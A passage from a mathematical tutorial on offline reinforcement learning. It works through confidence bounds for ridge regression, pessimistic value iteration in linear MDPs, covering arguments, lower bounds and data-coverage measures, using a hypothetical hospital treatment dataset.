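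M(u) = exp(uᵀz/σ − ½Σᵢ(uᵀφᵢ)²).

Each new record multiplies M(u) by a factor whose conditional expectation is at most 1. The expected value of M(u) is therefore at most 1, however the collector chooses the features. The most useful u would be one aligned with z, but that choice depends on the noise. The proof instead averages M(u) over a Gaussian u with covariance I/λ. The average also has expected value at most 1, and the integral works out to

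√(λᵈ/det Λ) · exp(zᵀΛ⁻¹z/(2σ²)).

By Markov's inequality, this exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The determinant term appears in the bound because the proof averages over u instead of using the right u, which is unknown. A stopping-time argument extends the result to all sample sizes at once, so the bound holds even if the collector uses the results to decide when to stop.

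The example uses σ = ½, δ = 0.05 and two weights that each lie between −1 and 1, so W = √2. The determinant term is log 101 + log 5 = 6.2 and the confidence term is 2 log 20 = 6.0. The noise part of β is ½√12.2 = 1.75 and the bias part is 1.41, so β = 3.16. The resulting penalties are 0.31 on axis 1, 1.41 on axis 2 and 1.02 on the diagonal.

The determinant term accounts for the choice of φ and the collector's choice of features, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of records along each direction. The confidence term accounts for unlucky noise. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises β only from 3.16 to 3.65. The bias term √λW accounts for shrinkage. The bound uses the same noise level σ for every record, so unusually reliable records reduce the penalty no more than others do unless the regression gives them more weight.

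For the example's 104 records, the formula bounds √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) by 3.5σ. The earlier confidence set for linear bandits from Dani and colleagues (2008), which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote for comparison, has a radius of about 121σ.

The bound is still loose in places. The true shrinkage on axis 1 is w⋆₁/101, or at most 0.01, but the formula allows 0.14 for it. Part of the excess comes from bounding noise and bias separately and adding the results. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, avoid that step by bounding the total squared distance between the observed rewards and their true means. For ridge regression, this route leads to

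β = √(σ²[log(det Λ/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)] + λW²).

In the example, β falls from 3.16 to 2.25, and every penalty shrinks by 29%.

### Where the factor √d comes from

The determinant of Λ is the product of its eigenvalues, and their sum is at most dλ + n when every feature vector has length at most 1. A product with a fixed sum is largest when all the factors are equal, so det Λ ≤ (λ + n/d)ᵈ and

β ≤ σ√(d log(1 + n/(dλ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λW.

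Usually √d appears in this form. It describes the worst case, in which the records are spread evenly over all directions. If every record pointed in the same direction, the determinant term would be log(1 + n/λ) for any number of features.

How much of this is necessary depends on what the bound has to cover. Suppose first that the features and a single direction φ are all fixed in advance. Then φᵀΛ⁻¹z is a weighted sum of independent noise terms, with standard deviation at most σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). For Gaussian noise, multiplying √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) by 1.96σ gives 95% confidence for any d.

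A learner that searches over actions needs the bound to hold for every φ it might choose. The largest value of |φᵀΛ⁻¹z|/√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over all φ is √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z), the length of the vector Λ^(−1/2)z. This vector has d coordinates, each with variance at most σ², so its typical length is up to σ√d. The factor √d therefore appears even with fixed data. If the collector responds to earlier rewards, the self-normalised bound adds a logarithm.

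The table gives the multiplier for the noise in units of σ, for Gaussian noise, 100 records on every axis, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Features d | One direction, fixed data | All directions, fixed data | All directions, adaptive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.45 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 4.28 | 7.22 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 11.15 | 21.62 |

The column for all directions with fixed data uses the chi-squared distribution, which requires Gaussian noise. For sub-Gaussian noise, Chandak and colleagues use the multiplier √(8d log 6 + 8 log(1/δ)), which does not grow with n. But its constants are so large that, with λ = 1, it is smaller than the self-normalised bound only above 1.6 million records per feature. Han and colleagues also assume fixed offline features, but they use the determinant formula, which remains valid and is smaller at ordinary sample sizes.

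The multiplier can be much smaller for a table of separate actions, where each action has its own indicator feature. Each axis is then a separate one-dimensional regression, and giving each axis a share δ/d of the failure probability is enough. For an axis with N records, the multiplier becomes σ√(log(1 + N/λ) + 2 log(d/δ)). With 100 axes and 100 records each, that is 4.5σ instead of 21.6σ, even with adaptive data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive their intervals for ordinary bandits similarly.

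### When the collector reacts to the results

Offline data can also be collected adaptively. The compliance assumption of Jin and colleagues allows even data recorded from an online learning algorithm. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier papers whose analysis was wrong because it ignored the dependence that adaptive collection creates.

A hypothetical trial shows how badly an ordinary interval can fail. An analyst fits 101 weights, one baseline for each of a hospital's 100 wards and one effect for a drug. In each ward, the first patient gets no drug, and the second gets it only if the first patient's outcome is below zero. The true baselines are all zero, the drug does nothing, and the noise is Gaussian.

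About 50 wards use the drug. When λ is small, the estimated effect is the average improvement from the first patient to the second in those wards. The first patients there had bad luck, so the second patients do better by 0.8σ on average through regression to the mean. The elliptical norm for the drug effect is √(2/50) = 0.2, so the error is typically 4σ times the norm. The ordinary interval allows only 1.96σ times the norm and misses the true effect in about 99% of datasets, even though the analyst chose the direction in advance. With more wards, the ratio of error to norm grows as the square root of their number. The self-normalised bound holds here because its noise multiplier is above 10σ for any λ up to 1.

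So for adaptive data, √d can be necessary even in one direction. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a stronger result for kernel regression, which is ridge regression with a possibly infinite set of features. They construct a kernel and an adaptive way of choosing the data such that, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one prespecified point is within a constant factor of the standard width. For that kernel, the determinant term grows as a power of n. If the features are independent of the noise, standard widths grow only logarithmically under suitable conditions on the kernel.

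For a finite number of features, Hu and Simchi-Levi cite an earlier lower bound by Khamaru and colleagues (2023), with a corresponding rate of √(d log n). Flynn and Reeb's bound shows that better constants are possible, but no formula that covers every adaptive dataset and every kernel can improve the rate. Whether particular commonly used kernels allow narrower intervals is an open question.

### A direction with no records

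Without the 4 records on axis 2, Λ = diag(101, 1) and the elliptical norm along that axis becomes 1/√λ = 1. As with the untried dose in the tabular case, ridge regression sets the weight to zero, so the error equals the true weight.

The penalty on axis 2 is β/√λ, which is the sum of W = 1.41 and a noise part of 1.63. No noise enters this estimate, so the noise part is slack from using one β in all directions. The assumption that ‖w⋆‖ ≤ W justifies the bound. The records would look the same whether the weight on axis 2 were 1 or −1, so we cannot use them to test the assumption, and collecting more records on axis 1 would not help.

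λ determines how the penalty is divided between the axes. The numbers below are for W = √2 with no records on axis 2.

| λ | β | Penalty on axis 1 | Penalty on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.09 | 0.21 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 0.30 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 1.09 | 1.54 |

A large λ brings the penalty on axis 2 close to W, but shrinkage then makes the estimate on axis 1 inaccurate. A small λ keeps the estimate on axis 1 accurate but makes the penalty on axis 2 very large. A very large penalty does little harm if the rewards have a known range, because a penalty of 3 already rules out an action whose mean lies between −1 and 1. Reducing λ further eventually also increases the penalty on axis 1, through the determinant, but the increase is slow, and the penalty is 0.25 at λ = 10⁻⁶.

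A large λ is also riskier when W is wrong. Suppose the true weight on axis 2 is −0.8 and the analyst assumes W = 0.1. With λ = 100, β is 2.29 and the penalty on axis 2 is 0.23, so the lower bound is −0.23. This bound is too high in every dataset, and the failure is unrelated to δ. With λ = 1, the same mistaken W gives a lower bound of −1.73, which is still correct because of the slack in the noise part of β.

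The analyst must also choose λ before looking at the data, because the proof averages over a distribution that depends on λ. Trying ten values and keeping the one with the smallest penalties is valid only if each value's bound uses δ/10 in place of δ, which adds 2 log 10 = 4.6 under the square root. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) describes a more elaborate way to tune λ from the data while still giving explicit confidence bounds.

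### Changing the units

Least squares without λ makes the same predictions whether a dose is measured in grams or milligrams. In ridge regression, changing the unit changes both the predictions and the pessimism penalty.

Suppose axis 2 has its 4 records again and measures a dose in units of 100 mg. Switching to grams changes the feature vector (0, 1) to (0, 0.1) and Λ to diag(101, 1.04). The elliptical norm for the same dose falls from 0.45 to 0.098, slightly below the norm on the axis with 100 records, even though the patients and their outcomes haven't changed.

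The weight per gram is ten times the weight per 100 mg, so W has to rise from 1.41 to about 10.05. This makes β 11.7 and the penalty for the dose 1.15. The bound is valid again, but the penalty on axis 1 has risen from 0.31 to 1.16 because both axes share the same β.

If the analyst forgets to change W, the penalty for the dose is only 0.30, and λ shrinks the estimate to about 4% of the average observed reward. A dose with a true mean of −0.8 would typically get an estimate of −0.03 and a lower bound of −0.33, far above the true mean. The convention that feature vectors have length at most 1 does not prevent this, since it allows arbitrarily small features.

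Multiplying every feature by the same number c causes less trouble. If W is rescaled to match, the penalty changes as it would if λ were replaced by λ/c². When features have different units, the analyst can replace λI with any positive definite matrix fixed in advance, and the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues still applies. The analyst can then regularise each feature by a different amount, with a matching assumption about each weight.

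Dropping λ and measuring the noise against the data alone would be more convenient. The measure would be zᵀG⁺z, where G = Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse. It does not depend on the units of the features. For fixed features and Gaussian noise, it has a chi-squared distribution scaled by σ², with one degree of freedom for each linearly independent direction in the data.

*Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for adaptive data, this works only with a single feature. With d = 1 and noise between −1 and 1, the expected value of zᵀG⁺z is at most of order log n, whatever the size of the features. With the same noise and two or more features, a data collector can push the expected value arbitrarily close to n, the largest value possible.

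The collector does this by making each new feature vector much longer than the earlier ones and choosing its direction so that new noise never cancels the old. Dividing all the vectors by a common factor leaves zᵀG⁺z unchanged, so the construction also works when every vector has length at most 1. The early vectors are then very short and barely affect the standard bound, because λ is much larger than their contribution to Λ.

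A bound without λ is possible if the collector cannot choose feature vectors so precisely. Chen, Qian and colleagues assume that there is a fixed distribution such that, given the earlier features, the probability that the next feature vector falls in any set is at most C times the probability of that set under the fixed distribution. Then zᵀG⁺z is at most of order σ²(√(dCn log(n/δ)) + log(1/δ)) with high probability. In a direction where the number of records grows in proportion to n, this bound gives a width of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, which shrinks more slowly than the n^(−1/2) given by the standard bound with λ and W.

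## Pessimistic value iteration in a linear MDP

The elliptical bound covers regression on observed rewards. PEVI also needs a valid bound at earlier steps, where the regression targets contain estimated values. Jin and colleagues prove such a bound for linear MDPs, but their proof requires a penalty about √d times as large.

### The algorithm line by line

PEVI takes the K trajectories, a ridge parameter λ and a penalty multiplier β as input. It sets V̂_{H+1} to zero, then does the following for h = H, …, 1.

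1. Compute the covariance matrix Λₕ = Σ_τ φ(sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ)φ(sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ)ᵀ + λI.
2. Regress the targets on the features, which gives ŵₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ(sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ)(rₕ^τ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁^τ)).
3. Subtract the penalty, so that Q̄ₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵₕ − β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)).
4. Truncate Q̄ₕ to the interval from 0 to H − h + 1, and call the result Q̂ₕ.
5. Let π̂ₕ(s) be the action with the largest Q̂ₕ(s,a), and let V̂ₕ(s) be that largest value.

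The penalty at step h affects the choice of action there. It also lowers V̂ₕ, which lowers the targets at step h − 1. Uncertainty about a late action therefore lowers the estimated values of the earlier actions that lead to it. Truncation keeps every target between 0 and H, which limits how noisy the targets can be.

On the hospital's 320 records, with λ = 1 and β = 1 for illustration, PEVI computes these values (rounded to three decimals):

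| Step | Choice | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No drug after waiting | 0.542 | 0.096 | 0.446 |
| 2 | Half dose after waiting | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.393 |
| 2 | Full dose after waiting | 0.625 | 0.380 | 0.244 |
| 1 | Operate | 0.617 | 0.071 | 0.546 |
| 1 | Wait | 0.442 | 0.091 | 0.351 |

The full dose still has the highest estimate, but it now has the lowest lower bound of the three. The step-1 regression target for waiting is 0.446, instead of 0.65 under fitted value iteration, so PEVI chooses to operate, which is optimal. PEVI's value of 0.546 is a correct lower bound on the true cure rate of 0.62. In this dataset, every penalty exceeds the actual error, although no theorem guarantees this for β = 1.

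Chen and colleagues describe VI-LCB, a closely related algorithm for tabular MDPs with discounted rewards. Because there is no last step to start from, VI-LCB starts with values of zero and repeatedly applies a penalised backup, using transition probabilities estimated from the data.

### What compliance requires

The only assumption about the data is compliance. The dataset is compliant if, for every step h and trajectory τ, the pair (rₕ^τ, sₕ₊₁^τ) has the same distribution as a reward and next state drawn from the MDP at (sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ). The pair's distribution here is conditional on the state-action pairs at step h in trajectories 1 to τ, and on the rewards and next states at step h in trajectories 1 to τ − 1.

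So earlier trajectories may influence which action the data collector takes, but once the state and action are known, those trajectories give no further information about the outcome. The definition allows adaptive collection, as in the ward trial, and even an adversary who picks actions to make the records unhelpful. It doesn't require the collector to explore, but it does rule out doctors who choose treatments using a symptom that affects recovery but is missing from the recorded state.

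### A target fitted to the same records

For a function V of the next state, the noise in record τ at step h is

εₕ^τ(V) = rₕ^τ + V(sₕ₊₁^τ) − (BₕV)(sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ).

Suppose first that V is fixed before data collection and takes values between 0 and H − 1. Compliance then gives the noise a conditional mean of zero, and its size is at most H, so the self-normalised bound applies with σ = H. The bound on the true weights, W = H√d, follows from the normalisation of the linear MDP, so it needs no separate assumption. A multiplier β of order H√(d log K) would therefore be enough.

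But PEVI fits V̂ₕ₊₁ to the later steps of the same trajectories, so the target at step h evaluates V̂ₕ₊₁ at a state, sₕ₊₁^τ, that helped determine V̂ₕ₊₁.

This dependence can invalidate the fixed-function bound. Consider a two-step problem with one action, which leads to one of a million equally likely states. Each state has its own indicator feature and gives a reward of 1. Suppose 100 trajectories reach 100 different states. With λ = 1 and no penalty, the regression at step 2 estimates a value of ½ for those 100 states and zero for the rest. Every target at step 1 is then ½, so the regression at step 1 returns 0.495. It should estimate the average of V̂₂ over all million states, which is 0.00005.

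The error is about 5 times the elliptical norm. For a fixed function with values between 0 and 1, the self-normalised bound allows a noise multiplier of only 1.6 at 95% confidence. With 10,000 trajectories, the error would be about 50 times the norm. Even a small penalty would reduce these estimates to zero, but a proof has to cover whatever function the algorithm produces.

### Covering every function PEVI could produce

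The proof avoids this dependence by making the bound hold for every function that PEVI might produce, so that it no longer matters how the data determine V̂ₕ₊₁. Each of these functions has the form

V(s) = maxₐ clip(φ(s,a)ᵀθ − β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s,a))),

where clip is the truncation in line 4. The vector θ has length at most H√(Kd/λ), and Σ is a matrix whose eigenvalues are all at least λ. There are infinitely many such functions, so a union bound cannot treat them one by one. Jin and colleagues instead use a finite cover, a list of N functions such that every function in the class is within ε of some function on the list at every state.

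They apply the self-normalised bound to each function on the list, allowing each a failure probability of ξ/(HN), where ξ is the failure probability for the whole algorithm. They then replace V̂ₕ₊₁ by its nearest neighbour on the list, which changes the noise in each record by at most 2ε. With λ = 1 and ε = dH/K, the accumulated noise zₕ = Σ_τ φ(sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ)εₕ^τ(V̂ₕ₊₁) satisfies

zₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹zₕ ≤ 2H²(2 log(HN/ξ) + d log(1 + K) + 4d²)

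at all steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. The last term pays for the replacement, and log N pays for having a whole list of functions.

It remains to count the list. Truncating two functions or taking their maximum over actions cannot increase the largest distance between them, so covering the linear parts and the penalties is enough. A grid over the vectors θ needs at most (1 + 4R/ε)ᵈ points, where R is the largest allowed length, and the logarithm of that number grows like d. The penalty depends on the matrix β²Σ⁻¹, which has d² entries. A grid over matrices has a number of points exponential in d², so its logarithm grows like d². With B as an upper limit on β, the total is

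log N ≤ d log(1 + 4R/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d B²/(ε²λ)).

The second logarithm contains ε² because the penalty is a square root, so a change of ε² in the matrix can change the penalty by about ε. The proof uses B = 2β. For d = H = 10, a million trajectories, ξ = 0.05 and β = dH√log(2dHK/ξ), the vector contributes 210 to log N and the matrix about 3,530.

So zₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹zₕ is at most of order d²H² times a logarithm. Taking the square root gives the multiplier in the theorem,

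β = c·dH√log(2dHK/ξ), with λ = 1.

The choice of β is circular, because β determines the size of the class, the class determines the cover, and the cover determines how large β must be. But β enters the cover only through a logarithm, so a large enough constant c makes β large enough. The last step of the proof requires 36 + 8 log(64c²) ≤ c²/4, which holds from about c = 22.

Without penalties, the class would contain only truncated maxima of linear functions. Its log N would grow like d, and a multiplier of order √d·H would cover the errors of plain fitted value iteration. The extra √d comes from the matrix inside the penalty. Comparing V̂ₕ₊₁ with a fixed reference function in the analysis can remove this factor.

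### Splitting the data

A simpler way to break the dependence is to divide the K trajectories into H equal groups and use a different group for each step's regression, as Jin and colleagues do. V̂ₕ₊₁ then depends only on trajectories outside group h, so the bound for a fixed function applies and the proof needs no cover.

The data split assigns the earliest trajectories to step H, the next group to step H − 1, and so on. This order matters when data collection is adaptive. If V̂ₕ₊₁ were estimated from trajectories collected after group h, it could still depend on the noise in that group, because later actions may have responded to the group's outcomes.

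Splitting lowers β from order dH to order √d·H, ignoring logarithms. But it leaves each regression with only K/H records, so the elliptical norms grow by a factor of √H. For evenly spread features, the guarantee changes from order d^(3/2)H²/√K to order dH^(5/2)/√K, so splitting helps when H is smaller than d. Splitting is more valuable for kernel regression, where the cover can otherwise be so large that the penalty becomes useless.

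Some later work writes PEVI's penalty with √d. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) builds one covariance matrix from all the transitions and uses a width proportional to √(d log(N/δ)), where N is now the number of transitions. It cites the linear theorem of Jin and colleagues, but that theorem has d where this width has √d, and their proof obtains √d only when the data are split.

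### The theorem and its corollary

With this β, the penalty is a valid bound, and the general theorem for pessimistic algorithms applies. If the data are compliant with a linear MDP, then with probability at least 1 − ξ,

V₁^π⋆(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2β Σₕ E_π⋆[√(φ(sₕ,aₕ)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(sₕ,aₕ))]

for every initial state s₁, where π⋆ is the optimal policy. The linear MDP assumption keeps the backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ linear in φ despite the penalty and truncation inside it.

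The theorem assumes nothing about coverage. If the data don't cover the optimal policy's path, the norms on the right-hand side are large and the bound is uninformative but still valid. Jin and colleagues also give the norms a Bayesian interpretation. In a linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the weights and noise of variance 1, another record at φ would add ½ log(1 + φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) nats of information about the weights, which is about half the squared norm when the norm is small. The bound is therefore small when more records along the optimal policy's path would add little information about the weights.

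Getting a rate in K requires a coverage condition. Suppose that for some constant c† > 0, with probability at least 1 − ξ/2,

Λₕ ⪰ I + c†K·E_π⋆[φ(sₕ,aₕ)φ(sₕ,aₕ)ᵀ | s₁]

at every step and for every initial state, where A ⪰ B means that A − B has no negative eigenvalues. In every feature direction, the data must then contain at least c† times as much as K trajectories of the optimal policy would be expected to contain. If a third of the hospital's doctors always followed the optimal policy, c† would be close to ⅓ for a large dataset. Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the suboptimality is at most

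c′·d^(3/2)H²√(log(4dHK/ξ)/K),

where c′ depends only on c and c†.

The multiplier β contributes dH to this bound, and the sum over steps contributes another H. The remaining √d comes from the norms. By Jensen's inequality, the expected norm at step h is at most the square root of the trace of the matrix E_π⋆[φφᵀ]Λₕ⁻¹. The coverage condition limits each of the matrix's d eigenvalues to 1/(c†K), so the expected norm is at most √(d/(c†K)).

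If the optimal policy's features span only r directions at each step, √r replaces √d in the bound. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, r = 1 and the bound is of order dH²/√K. Jin and colleagues obtain the d^(3/2)H²/√K rate again for independent trajectories from a behaviour policy that covers all directions well enough that the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] is at least a constant divided by d.

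### Two problems that the data can barely tell apart

To find out how much of this loss is unavoidable, Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a compliant dataset such that the expected ratio

suboptimality / Σₕ E_π⋆[√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ)]

is at least a positive constant, which does not depend on d, H or K.

In this construction, every episode starts in the same state, with A ≥ 3 possible actions. Action j leads to a good state with probability pⱼ and otherwise to a bad one, and the learner stays there for the rest of the episode. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and the bad state gives 0. One indicator feature for each first action and one for each of the two final states make this a linear MDP with d = A + 2. Only the first action matters, so the dataset amounts to nⱼ coin flips for each action j, where nⱼ is the number of episodes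 that begin with that action.

The proof compares two versions of this MDP. Action 1 has the higher success probability in one and action 2 has it in the other, while all the remaining actions share the lower probability. The gap between the two probabilities is

¼√(3/(2(n₁ + n₂))),

which is too small to detect reliably with n₁ + n₂ flips. With 100 flips of each action, the probabilities are 0.511 and 0.489. Any rule's chances of choosing wrongly in the two versions then add up to at least ½. For H = 10, a wrong choice costs 9 × 0.0217 = 0.195, so every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.049 in one of the versions.

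In general, the loss is of order H/√n when n₁ and n₂ are both of order n. The sum of elliptical norms is at most of the same order, because a constant fraction of the trajectories reaches each final state. The ratio of the loss to this sum therefore stays above a positive constant.

The upper bound multiplies the same sum by 2c·dH√log(2dHK/ξ), so the upper and lower bounds differ by factors of d, H, and the square root of a logarithm. The abstract's statement that pessimism is "minimax optimal" holds only up to these factors.

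On the MDPs in the construction, all of this gap comes from the upper bound. Jin and colleagues also analyse a version of PEVI with a penalty designed for these MDPs, which treats the values of the two final states as known and penalises only the first action. It loses at most

2(H − 1)√(log(2A/ξ)/(1 + n⋆)),

where n⋆ is the number of flips of the best action. This agrees with the lower bound up to the logarithm. With A = 3, H = 10, ξ = 0.05 and 100 flips of each of the first two actions, the tailored guarantee is 3.9, while the linear theorem with c = 1 gives about 360. These MDPs therefore cannot show that any of the factor dH is necessary, though harder ones might.

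One of the two √d factors in β is unavoidable in the worst case, and a better algorithm can remove the other. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves a lower bound of √d times a sum of elliptical norms that gives more weight to records with less variable outcomes. The bound holds when K is at least of order d⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and an algorithm in the same paper matches it for large enough K.

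In the tabular case, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the minimax rate as √(H³SC⋆/K), where S is the number of states and C⋆ again limits how much more often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair than the data do. When the optimal policy is deterministic, PEVI's guarantee is dH²√(SC⋆/K), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of state-action pairs. This is larger than the minimax rate by a factor of d√H.

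As the same overview points out, minimax rates cannot show which environments and behaviour policies make offline learning easy.

### How large the guarantee is

Suppose that d = H = 10, K is one million, ξ = 0.05 and c = 1. Suppose also that every feature vector has length 1 and that the records spread evenly over all directions. Each elliptical norm is then about √(d/K) = 0.0032. The logarithm is 22.1, so β = 100 × √22.1 = 470, and the guarantee is

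2 × 470 × 10 × 0.0032 ≈ 30.

No return can exceed 10, so every policy satisfies this bound, including the worst one.

The choice c = 1 is also smaller than the published proof allows, but more careful accounting recovers most of the difference. The targets lie in an interval of length H, so σ = H/2 is enough where the proof uses H. A coarser cover with ε = 0.01 also works, because replacing V̂ₕ₊₁ with its neighbour in the cover adds at most 2ε√K = 20 to β.

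| Calculation | β | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with c = 1 | 470 | 30 |
| Formula with c = 22, as the proof requires | 10,300 | 650 |
| Covering argument with σ = H/2 and ε = 0.01 | 420 | 26 |
| Split data with σ = H/2 | 82 | 16 |

Splitting gives the smallest of the four guarantees because it avoids the large logarithm from the cover, even though its order is the same when d = H. All four are still above 10.

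A learner that used β = 470 would also learn nothing, because the penalty at each step would be 1.5 and the largest possible reward is 1. At step 10, every penalised value would be negative and truncated to zero. The targets at step 9 would then contain only rewards, so the same thing would happen there and at every earlier step. All actions would tie, and the policy would depend on how the program breaks ties. The same problem arises with the hospital's records. With c = 1, the theorem gives β = 34 and a penalty of 2.4 for operating. A cure rate of 0.62 would exceed its penalty only after about 3,800 recorded operations.

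Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except the accuracy as a constant in reinforcement learning bounds, since those other factors can determine whether learning is feasible. Although the guarantee here shrinks at a 1/√K rate, with c = 1 it falls to 10 only at about 10 million trajectories and to 1 at about 1.2 billion.

At this rate, four times as much data of the same kind roughly halves the guarantee. The theorem also shows which data matter. If all million trajectories followed the same path as the optimal policy, each norm would be 0.001 and the guarantee would be 9.4. Adding another million trajectories off that path would change the guarantee only through the logarithm in β. An analyst can use this comparison to decide which records to collect, even when the guarantee exceeds the largest possible return.

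The bound does not predict the loss of a particular learned policy, which may be far smaller. It also does not provide a usable β. Lowering β until the penalties no longer erase the estimates, as with β = 1 for the hospital, preserves the relative sizes of the penalties within each step but loses the theorem's guarantee that they exceed the errors.

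## Coverage: what the data must contain

PEVI's guarantee against a comparator π is 2β times the sum over steps of E_π[√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ)]. This guarantee is useful only if the data contain enough information about the features that π visits, a property called coverage. Different measures of coverage can give very different results for the same policy and data.

Fix one step and drop the subscript h. Let ρ_π(s,a) be the probability that π visits (s,a) at this step, and let ρ_D(s,a) be the share of the K records at (s,a). Let Σ_π = E_π[φφᵀ], and let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the records, so that Λ = KΣ_D + λI. Let φ̄ = E_π[φ] be the comparator's mean feature vector.

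| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Density ratio, C_dens | largest value of ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a) |
| Relative eigenvalue, C_eig | largest value of uᵀΣ_πu / uᵀΣ_Du over vectors u |
| Expected norm | E_π[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] |
| Norm of the mean | √(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄) |

The density ratio and the relative eigenvalue compare two distributions, so collecting more data from the same distribution doesn't change them. The two norms also depend on the amount of data and shrink like 1/√K.

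### Carrying errors from the data to the comparator

Regression keeps the average squared error small on the records, but the guarantee needs small errors where the comparator goes. For any error function e,

E_π[e²] ≤ C_dens · E_D[e²],

because no pair counts more than C_dens times as much on the left as on the right. This is the oldest approach. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, trace it to papers from 2007 and 2008, and many papers call the ratio a concentrability coefficient. The C⋆ of Rashidinejad and colleagues is the same ratio for the optimal policy. If there is only one state and the behaviour policy flips a coin between two actions, the ratio for a deterministic comparator is 2 at every step, whereas importance weights grow exponentially with the horizon.

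The conversion works because squared errors are never negative, so it can fail for signed quantities. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) constructs two one-step problems with finite density ratios. A broad class of rules for updating a parameterised policy has constant average regret on at least one of them, even with unlimited data and exact values.

The density ratio allows for any error function at all. In a linear MDP, the regression error before truncation is linear, e = uᵀφ for some vector u, and a smaller constant will do. Consider all the linear errors whose average square on the data is 1, meaning uᵀΣ_Du = 1. When λ is negligible, the three feature-based measures answer different questions about them:

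- √C_eig is the largest root-mean-square error under π, max_u √(E_π[(uᵀφ)²]).
- √K times the norm of the mean is the largest average error under π, max_u |E_π[uᵀφ]|.
- √K times the expected norm is E_π[max_u |uᵀφ|], which allows a different worst u at every feature vector.

A single regression has only one error vector u, so the expected norm accounts for a combination of errors that cannot all occur together. This norm appears in PEVI's guarantee because PEVI subtracts a separate penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair.

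### Which measure bounds which

For any λ ≥ 0, two chains of inequalities follow:

norm of the mean ≤ √(C_eig/K) ≤ √(C_dens/K)

norm of the mean ≤ expected norm ≤ √(d·C_eig/K).

So a finite density ratio implies a finite relative eigenvalue, and a finite relative eigenvalue makes both norms small once K is large. The converses do not hold in general. But with one indicator feature per state-action pair, C_eig and C_dens are equal, because an error can then be concentrated on a single pair.

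The expected norm can be smaller or larger than √(C_eig/K). Suppose there are two indicator features, and the comparator visits the second 1% of the time, but it appears in only 0.01% of the records. Then C_eig is 100 and √(C_eig/K) is 10/√K, but the expected norm is only about 2/√K because the poorly covered feature has a weight of 1% in the average. The expected norm is larger when the data and the comparator are both spread evenly over 100 indicator features. In that case C_eig is 1, so √(C_eig/K) is 1/√K, while the expected norm is 10/√K.

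*Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) proves a simpler ordering for the mean of the squared norm, C_eig ≤ E_π[φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ] ≤ d·C_eig. The paper attributes this quantity to Jin and colleagues, whose theorem instead contains the mean of the unsquared norm. That mean can be much smaller when the comparator seldom visits the badly covered features, as in the 1% example.

### Untried actions and cancelling errors

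The table applies the measures to four comparators, with λ = 1 in the norms and λ ignored in the relative eigenvalue.

| Records | Comparator | C_dens | C_eig | Expected norm | Norm of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, step 2 | Wait, then full dose | ∞ | 67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Λ = diag(101, 5) | Even split between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | ∞ | 17 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Λ = diag(101, 1) | The same even split | ∞ | ∞ | 0.80 | 0.06 |
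| Λ = diag(101, 1) | Always (0, 1) | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The hospital never gave the full dose, so the density ratio is infinite. But the features (1, a)/√2 for doses 0 and ½ span the features of every dose. Ignoring λ, the squared norm for the full dose is 0.21, so the 120 waiting patients determine its cure rate about as precisely as five direct trials would. Jiang and Xie cite this as the advantage of the relative eigenvalue, which can be finite when the density ratio is infinite. This advantage depends on the cure rate staying linear up to the full dose, which records at doses 0 and ½ cannot confirm.

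In the second row, the data contain 100 records on axis 1 and 4 on axis 2. Both of the comparator's feature vectors have a squared norm of 0.36/101 + 0.64/5 = 0.132, so the expected norm is 0.36. The mean feature vector, (0.6, 0), has a squared norm of 0.0036. The difference of 0.128 is the variance of Λ^(−1/2)φ under the comparator, by an identity in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*.

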